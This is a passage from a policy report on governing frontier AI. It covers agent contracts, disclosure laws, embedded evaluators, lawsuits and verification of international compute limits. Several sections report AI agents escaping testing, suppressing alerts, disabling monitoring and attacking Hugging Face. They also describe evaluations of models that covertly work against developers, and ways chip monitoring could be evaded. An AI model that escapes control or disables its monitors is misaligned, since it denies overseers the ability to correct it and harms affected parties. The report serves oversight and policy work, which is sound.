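Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, including during an action. This is true for any agent, even one that a criminal has hijacked. They also prove that the contract can end in only one of three ways: it never starts, it settles after the agent reaches the goal, or the Airlock terminates it on the agreed terms. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

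The theorems don't guarantee that the agent finishes its task, because an agent that can't find the proofs will get nothing done. They also don't guarantee that a bank completes a transfer once the Airlock has ordered it.

These results depend on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means for the trip |
|---|---|
| **The checker is sound** | It never accepts a false proof about the budget |
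| **The models of the tools are complete** | No booking can have an effect that its model leaves out |
| **The Airlock's own steps keep the contract** | The contract starts only if the clauses hold, and ends properly |
| **The Airlock runs as designed** | Nobody changes the hotel after the proof has passed |
| **The records match the world** | The hotel has charged no more than the recorded maximum |
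| **The clauses are adequate** | Keeping them gives the family the protection it wanted |
| **The agent is isolated** | It cannot send the passport or make a payment by any other route |

Several of the assumptions depend on outsiders, such as a hotel that honors the agreed price, though none concerns the agent's honesty or skill. The paper suggests that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption and what happens if it fails.

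The code and computer-checked versions of the proofs are public. The paper covers one agent under one contract, and does not test whether agents can find the proofs they need in time or whether ordinary people can write contracts that match their intentions.

Proof-Carrying Contracts binds an agent's actions through a controlled interface, but not a company's conduct. If a developer put its AI research agent in an Airlock with a clause against training runs above a certain size, the agent could not start such a run, but an engineer could still start one by hand or use another agent outside the Airlock. Binding the company would require every route to its chips to pass through the same control. A flexHEG on every chip would provide this, but it does not exist yet.

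### When the rule holds but its purpose fails

A device enforces the rule that people wrote, which may not be the one they needed. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but forgets to say that their dates must match. An AI agent could prove that every booking met the contract's terms and still arrange a useless trip. They suggest having another AI system search for such cases before the parties sign, and ask the parties whether each result is what they wanted.

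A guarantee processor also cannot distinguish a user who wants to repair security holes from one who wants to exploit them, because a model performs much the same computation to find them in either case. Developers could stay below a compute limit by training several specialised models and combining them. Petrie and colleagues expect the combined system to be weaker than a single large model, so they would set the limit lower to compensate. They would also have developers report what each model is for, which brings back the human judgement that the device was meant to replace.

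Weights that leave the protected chips raise a similar issue, because a developer could train them further on ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues think this further training would probably add no more capability than a tenfold increase in computing power. If the danger began at 10²⁷ operations, a cautious rule would therefore lock the weights of every model trained with more than 10²⁶.

People will find some of these gaps only after a rule is in force. Regular firmware updates let them correct a shared rule, but nobody can correct a binding commitment until it expires. A six-month commitment limits how long a mistake can last but gives rivals only six months of certainty at a time.

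## Turning disclosure into an enforceable duty

Chips that signed records of their own use could show how much computing power went into a model, but not that an agent escaped from a test last month or that the company plans to hand its AI research to an unannounced model. Only people inside the company know such things at first, so outsiders depend on it to disclose them.

A transparency agreement can be a contract, a condition of a licence or a statute. In each case, it has to specify the information to be disclosed, the recipient, the deadline, and what happens if the developer says nothing or lies. The terms below are illustrative.

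| What the developer discloses | To whom | When | If nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Results of dangerous-capability tests** | Regulator in full, public in summary | Before internal use, and again before release | The developer may not use the model |
| **Incidents** | Regulator, then rivals with similar systems and the public | Within 72 hours | A fine that grows with the delay |
| **Plans for large training runs** | Regulator only | 30 days before the start | The run may not start |
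| **Internal use of unreleased models** | Regulator and auditor | Every three months | The auditor may read the logs directly |
| **Security of the weights** | Auditor, who publishes only a pass or a fail | Yearly, and after any theft | The auditor records a fail |

The recipients differ because information that helps one reader can help another do harm. Thieves can use a list of security holes, but a rival that runs similar agents needs to know quickly how an agent escaped. A foreign state might receive only the auditor's conclusions.

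A regulator can see that a scheduled report is late. Nobody outside the company knows that an incident report is due, so the agreement has to make concealment cost more than confession. Suppose that news of an incident would cost the developer *B* in lost customers and legal bills, that the incident would come out anyway with probability *q*, and that the penalty for having hidden it is *P*. Reporting costs *B*, and hiding costs *q*(*B* + *P*) on average. Reporting is at least as cheap when

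*P* ≥ *B* × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

If *B* is $100 million and the chance of exposure is 20%, the penalty must be at least $400 million. If the chance is 50%, $100 million is enough. Protecting employees who speak up, or giving outsiders access, can therefore deter as much as a much larger fine.

An agreement can also hold a named person responsible for a false statement. Since 2002, chief executives of American listed companies have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. The AI laws described below fine the company instead.

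### Documents and access

Readers of a published safety report see what the company chose to write, but an examiner with access to the test records can check whether the report is true. Apollo Research, a laboratory that looks for covert misbehaviour in AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that even testing the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks, it argues, arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and others depend on the company's monitors and procedures, which a test of the model does not cover. A test of the finished product could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because the attack happened much earlier in development.

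Legislators first required developers to produce documents. The law firm Cooley observes in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that the Californian and New York laws and parts of the European one generally make developers assess their risks and describe how they manage them, whereas Illinois has added an independent check. Anthropic supported the state laws but wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

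### Four laws

| Law | Fullest duties apply to | Incident report due | Outside check | Largest fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission may examine the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
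| **California, SB 53** | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | The same, since an amendment in 2026 | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Large frontier developers, on the Californian model | 72 hours | Yearly independent audit | Higher for repeat violations | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |

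Under the European act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold. It must test the model, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Most of the paperwork goes to the Commission's AI Office on request, and the public sees little of it. But the Commission can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can ask for the source code. A developer that refuses access can be punished in the same way as one that breaks the other rules. None of the three American laws gives a public authority a comparable right to examine a model.

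The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, it cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made the assessments of internal use confidential. An earlier draft also required outside audits, but only from 2030. The delay was meant to give the AI auditing industry, which a California State Assembly committee called nascent, time to grow.

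The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that it would have required annual audits and allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the fines would have been at most $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for each later one.

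Illinois revived the audit requirement by obliging each large developer to retain an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publication of the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, since a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for each state. However, a compliance audit checks only whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can still pass.

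### The largest fine against one company's revenue

News reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion. The maximum European fine of 3% would be $390 million, or eleven days of revenue. California's $1 million fine equals what the company took in every 40 minutes. The €15 million floor on the European maximum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

In the example above, where an incident costs $100 million and has a 20% chance of coming out, the European maximum falls just short of the $400 million needed to make reporting worthwhile. California would need to prove 400 separate violations to reach that sum. The European fine also depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so if a developer's revenue has tripled since then, a fine of 3% amounts to 1% of current revenue. Anthropic's June proposal would tie civil penalties to global annual revenue and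 raise them for repeated violations.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have fined a developer under any of these laws. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation in February 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California’s AI safety law* (2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk without applying safeguards that, on the group's reading, the company's framework required for that rating. OpenAI considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident in its compliance.

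In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times during the year. OpenAI's compliance framework, published in May, promises to give every new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), citing Fortune, reports the group's claim that OpenAI published no such levels for GPT-5.6, its preview or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denies a breach. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no separate category for loss of control. If a court agreed with the Midas Project, it could fine OpenAI perhaps $3 million for the three releases. The dispute also exposes a weakness in the law's design, because companies write their own rules and are less likely to be found in breach of vague ones.

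When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, it relied on laws older than SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. One possible reason is that SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

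The complaint, on which no court has ruled, says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The state seeks $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, though it could count differently. The state also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and that every major laboratory faces the same problem (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

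### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can examine a company's work without waiting for a report or a subpoena. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of them ongoing access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei called this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it immediately. In November he made it one of his five principles for legislation.

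His precedent is bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an American regulator, keeps examiners permanently inside the largest national banks. These examiners are public officials with a legal right to inspect the banks' records. The banks pay for them through compulsory fees but cannot choose or dismiss them. The examiners publish almost nothing because their power comes from the orders and penalties the agency can impose. An AI evaluator has no such power, so it needs the right to publish instead.

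Regulators with both access and that power have sometimes achieved little. The OCC had resident examiners at Wells Fargo while employees there opened perhaps millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The agency's own review in 2017 found that its examiners had known of 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices by early 2010 and had not properly followed up on them. The OCC fined the bank in 2016.

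Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company laptops, desks and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

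METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The non-profit SecureBio has this level of access for its ongoing review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the division of work:

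- Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice;
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and separately tests its monitoring;
- Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training;
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

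Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not request removals because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something it cannot establish independently, Apollo may publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo rightly considers it essential to be able to describe its own restrictions, since readers are harder to mislead when they know what an examiner could not see.

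These terms fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the thezvi blog that welcomes the choice of assessors but compares Goodfire's part to contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI selects which staff Apollo may speak to and approves in advance the models, documents and researchers that Transluce may see. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

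Inspectors need enough time as well as access. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR researchers and a third from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. Six people who stay for months can follow up more leads, but the company still produces records faster than they can read them.

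### Who appoints, pays and dismisses

| Examiner | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resident bank examiner** | The regulator | The banks, through compulsory fees | The regulator |
| **Auditor of a listed company's accounts** | A committee of independent directors | The company | The same committee |
| **METR at Anthropic** | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic or METR |
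| **Auditor under the Illinois law** | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it hires another |

Under Anthropic's conditions, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and take no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. This removes one kind of pressure, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and no law yet obliges either company to invite the same one back. An evaluator with no other way to get access to a frontier company has a reason to soften its criticism. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that hid large debts.

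A developer can also shop for a lenient auditor. Suppose each auditor has a one-in-five chance of wrongly passing an unsafe developer, independently of the others. If the developer can hire five and publish only the report it likes, its chance of getting a pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Companies can sometimes choose their regulator too. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status to move from the OCC to an agency with a reputation for being gentler. Countrywide came close to collapse within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency.

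The best evidence on remedies comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

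Most of this could carry over to AI. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators with no financial ties to the developer and a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. A regulator could collect the fees and require its own consent before a developer dismissed an evaluator. It could also make developers register each assessment before it begins, so that nobody could quietly drop an unfavourable one. Repeating measurements is harder because, unlike a smoke reading, a judgement about misaligned AI often has no right answer. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors, and there are only a few, including METR and Apollo. A developer assigned one of its critics will probably complain of bias, just as critics now complain that evaluators are too friendly with developers.

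### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal documents that a company never showed its auditor. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the securities regulator 7%.

AI companies have had ways to keep employees quiet. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI released them from that promise after Vox reported the practice. California's law now forbids rules that stop covered employees from reporting a danger to the public or a breach of the act, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Employees who report through the company's internal channel are entitled to monthly updates on the investigation, according to Morrison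 Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Illinois has similar protections, including confidential channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's act leaves the matter to the state's general labour law.

California's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that someone has switched off a monitor must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. The act does not protect outside contractors, although AI companies use many of them.

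The law also offers informants no reward. The American securities regulator pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a successful case above $1 million, and it paid one informant $279 million in 2023. Under the same formula, California's maximum fine would yield a reward of at most $300,000 for a single violation, and a senior researcher may own shares worth many times that. Rewards can attract false or exaggerated reports, but one this small would not persuade such a researcher to risk losing those shares.

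### Trade secrets and faster rivals

In September, Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over the full text of reports.

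Their worry is reasonable. An evaluator who has read one company's training code could carry ideas to the next company, even without meaning to. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models. The parties have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded in one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Monitoring would discourage staff from talking freely, while the bar would worsen the shortage of evaluators and leave nobody who could compare two companies from the inside.

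Disclosure can also speed up a race even if nobody steals anything. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build a powerful AI first and choose how much safety to give up for speed. In their model, the danger increased as the teams knew more about each other's capabilities and their own. A team that does not know its position may be more careful than one that knows it is just behind and so has a strong reason to cut corners.

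Disclosure rules should sort information by what a rival could do with it. A report that agents had switched off their monitors helps competitors avoid the same accident and adds little to their capabilities. A description of a faster training method would add to their capabilities and do little for safety, so it should go only to a regulator or an evaluator. Some information could help with both, such as the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November report. California lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must explain the nature of each redaction as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. A neutral referee who could read that text would settle disputes over redactions better than either side.

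### Does disclosure change conduct?

Other industries offer decades of evidence on mandatory disclosure. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, and the reported total fell by about half in the first decade. But the factories supply their own figures. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared these figures with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions in lead and nitric acid did not match the readings.

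Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and concluded that the grades had no measurable effect. They attributed the apparent improvement to an unusual salmonella outbreak shortly before the grades were introduced, which made the later figures look good by comparison.

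The result for mines is more encouraging. A 2010 law required listed American companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Although the records were already on a government website, Hans Christensen and colleagues found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, compared with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. The law brought the same information to investors who could punish the company.

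Disclosure can also lead people to improve the reported figure instead of the thing it measures. David Dranove and colleagues found that after New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgeons' patients, hospitals operated on healthier patients and the sickest patients did worse. An AI developer could similarly avoid the tests most likely to reveal a danger, which is a reason to let the recipient of the disclosure choose the tests.

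Frontier AI has no equivalent of the diner who reads a restaurant's grade and eats elsewhere. Customers choose a model mainly for what it can do, and a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought it. Publication alone will therefore probably have less effect than it did for mines. Reporting to a regulator that can withhold permission for the next training run should have more effect, because a bad result could then block that run whether or not the public reads the report.

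AI companies have often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could make companies even more cautious about disclosure. The state's evidence includes OpenAI's own report that its agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a company lawyer might conclude that publishing the report was a mistake.

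Aviation regulators addressed the same problem by treating people who report their own violations more leniently. Since the 1970s, American pilots who unintentionally break a rule and report it to NASA within ten days have usually been able to avoid the penalty, unless the violation caused an accident. An AI law could likewise reduce the fine for prompt reports and reserve the largest fines for concealment. In the formula above, this lowers the cost of reporting and raises the cost of hiding. The regulator also wouldn't have to find every incident itself.

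## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Leniency may persuade a developer to confess to its own regulator, but a foreign rival can't count on hearing the confession. The rival will want to check for itself, and an inspection thorough enough to satisfy it could also reveal the model weights and training methods it needs to catch up. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off in their 2025 Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. They ask how one state (the verifier) could check another state's (the prover's) claims about its AI without learning much else. Companies could use many of the same methods to check each other.

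### What each method can show

Every method has gaps, so most proposals combine several. The table draws on the Oxford report, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | When states could use it |
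|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images, electricity data** | Where the large data centres are | Small sites; what the chips do | Now |
| **Declarations, sales records** | How many chips each owner should have | Smuggled or concealed chips | Now |
| **Inspections** | Whether the declared chips are there | What happens between visits | Now |
| **Power and network meters** | How hard the chips work and how much data they exchange | The content of the computation | Perhaps within months of a serious effort |
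| **Recomputing samples** | Whether declared work was what the owner said | Undeclared work | Once both sides have a data centre they trust |
| **Confidential computing** | Which program ran, without revealing its data | Tampering by a skilled state | Partly now |
| **Interviews, informants, spying** | Secret projects and intentions | Well-kept secrets | Now |

### Finding the chips

Governments can find the largest data centres from space. The usual unit for comparing AI chips is Nvidia's H100. Scher and colleagues, the MIRI researchers who wrote the draft agreement described below, note that one H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and its substations, transmission lines and waste heat are visible to satellites. The researchers think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with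 as few as 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

To find smaller sites, governments would have to track chips from the factory. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres don't train AI and the chip supply chain has only a few bottlenecks. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. But sales records don't show where smuggled chips end up, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

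A declaration gives inspectors a list to check, though it proves nothing by itself. If they find a large cluster that is not on the list, that is a breach, whatever the chips were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Cameras can cover the time between visits. Chips that report their own location would reduce the number of visits needed, but MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the location.

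### Finding out what the chips are doing

Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data as they adjust the weights together. Answering customers' questions requires much less, because only text has to go in and out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips. To check these limits, inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside it and a very slow link to everything else. It could still serve customers but could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a training run.

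Power meters reveal less. Training a model and serving it to customers use power in different patterns, but a state that wanted to cheat could disguise one as the other.

Inspectors can also use "compute accounting", which compares the work a data centre has explained with the work it could have done. For example, a site with 1,000 H100s provides 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If the owner can account for 700,000, the other 20,000 would be enough for a training run of about 7 × 10²² operations. The site could therefore have broken a limit of 10²² operations, but not one of 10²⁴.

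To confirm the owner's account, the verifier can recompute some of the work. This relies on hashes, short strings that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. A check would go as follows:

1. As each job runs, equipment that both sides trust records a hash of its code and data. The verifier gets only the hashes.
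2. Later, the verifier picks some jobs at random.
3. The prover sends the code and data for those jobs, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard.
4. Machines there confirm that the files match the hashes, run the jobs again, compare the results and check them against the agreed rules.
5. The verifier learns only whether each job passed.

The prover can't substitute innocent files in the third step because their hashes would not match.

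Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the hashes. One uses the confidential computing features of recent AI chips. These features already exist, but the UN board thinks they are unlikely to withstand everything a state could do. The other adds new devices to the network that record a hash of all traffic. These devices don't need the most advanced chips, so rival states could build them together or inspect them closely. Harack and colleagues think states could deploy off-chip equipment in as little as several months, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years. They say the cost and difficulty of the network scheme at full scale are still unknown.

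*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the network approach. The verifier records a hash and a time for all network traffic between a data centre and the outside world. If the prover can later show that its declared jobs account for all this traffic, the verifier has grounds to believe that the cluster did nothing else. Guards would also have to watch the doors, since somebody could carry data in or out on a disk.

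Recomputing an honestly reported job can give a slightly different result, because chips round numbers and order their calculations differently. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested a method that allows for these differences by re-running language models' answers with the same random choices and measuring how far the words diverged. From about 300 tokens, they could almost always tell when a provider had secretly substituted a more compressed version of the model. This was a laboratory test on answers to users, and checking a large training run would be harder. No rival states are known to have tried the whole procedure on each other's data centres.

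### What a random sample can establish

The verifier doesn't need to recompute everything. Suppose that a data centre divides its declared work into segments of equal size, and that 1% of them break the rules. A segment chosen at random is clean with probability 0.99, so the probability that 300 random segments include at least one bad one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This result hardly depends on whether there are 100,000 segments or 100 million, as long as the prover cannot predict which ones the verifier will choose. The rarer the violations, the more segments the verifier has to check.

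| Share of segments that break the rules | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| **10%** | 29 |
| **1%** | 299 |
| **0.1%** | 2,995 |
| **0.01%** | 29,956 |

In a very large data centre, 1% of the work is far too much to miss. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, in under three hours. One percent of its work in a year is about thirty times that limit. A single run of 10²⁴ operations would be only about 0.03% of the year's work, and the verifier would need about 9,400 checks to have a 95% chance of finding part of it.

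The calculation also assumes that each check gives the right answer. If a check detects a bad segment only 80% of the time, 300 checks will find at least one bad segment 91% of the time instead of 95%. If one honest segment in 1,000 fails by mistake, about a quarter of honest data centres would have at least one failure among 300 checks. The parties would therefore need to agree on a second test to run before treating a failure as a breach.

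Now suppose the prover declares 100,000 chips, uses them honestly, and hides another 10,000 elsewhere. None of the declared segments break the rules, so the verifier will find no violation whether it checks 300 segments or all of them. A clean sample is evidence only about the chips it came from, and the hidden chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours.

### People who know about hidden machines

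Verifiers depend heavily on people to find hidden machines. A secret data centre needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to informants and their families, since someone who exposes a secret government project may not be safe in their own country. Inspectors could also interview researchers, with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

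Harack and colleagues wouldn't rest an agreement on such testimony alone, because people can lie, leak secrets or stay silent out of fear. But they note that states could set up this kind of check comparatively quickly. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects informants and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to detect covert projects. Both judgements seem right, because technical checks are more reliable on known machines but can't begin until somebody has found them.

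### MIRI's draft agreement

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues shows how these methods might fit together. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead, and other countries would join. The draft divides training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² operations** | Free |
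| **10²² to 10²⁴** | The developer submits its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing. Only listed techniques are allowed. |
| **Above 10²⁴** | Banned |
| **Further training of an existing model, above 10²³** | Banned |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model in 2024, so the limit would have ruled it out. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore set the compute limit below the level at which they expect danger.

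Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and either move it to a declared site or declare its current site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. That many chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. If inspectors could not determine what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

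The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or help developers evade the checks. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

### From suspicion to response

Suppose an aluminium smelter in a member country uses a lot of electricity but seems to ship no metal. Another member complains. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not satisfy the complainant, an executive council can order a "challenge inspection". The accused country must then admit inspectors within 24 hours, and other members may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. If inspectors find undeclared chips, the council can impose closer monitoring, call for sanctions or demand that the country hand the chips over.

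Ten thousand H100s in the smelter could exceed the limit several times in the week this takes. That need not be a disaster, because the limit is deliberately low, and a run a hundred times the limit would take the same chips almost four months.

The procedure is much weaker against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They would be the council's only members at first, and the council needs their consensus to order an inspection or rule that there has been a breach, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though Scher notes that no country has ever demanded one.

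If these steps fail, any member may take "protective actions" against a project that threatens to build superintelligence, including sabotage by hacking and, as a last resort, military strikes. It need not ask the council first, and other members promise not to retaliate. The same applies to countries that never joined. A member can leave on 12 months' notice, but must first give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It is hard to believe that a nuclear power would keep its promise not to retaliate if another nuclear power attacked its data centres.

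### The case for the draft and against it

Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of human extinction, which some experts consider realistic, would justify a halt, and that a halt must cover everyone. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think states can enforce a halt now because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a few manufacturers. As states wait, the number of chips will grow, and merely running existing models will become more dangerous. States would also benefit from joining, since only members could buy AI chips and operate large clusters.

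The first objection concerns feasibility. The draft gives countries 120 days to find every covered cluster, but according to its own appendix, the search for those with 16 to 100 chips is expected to last until the second year. Smuggled chips make the search harder, since 100,000 of them in groups of 16 would be spread across 6,250 sites, each lawful on its own. The draft bans linking such groups to train one model, but inspectors would struggle to detect this. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers includes one on how far training across scattered sites threatens controls on computing power. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that such training will work almost as well as training in one place, and conclude that verification must then extend to small data centres.

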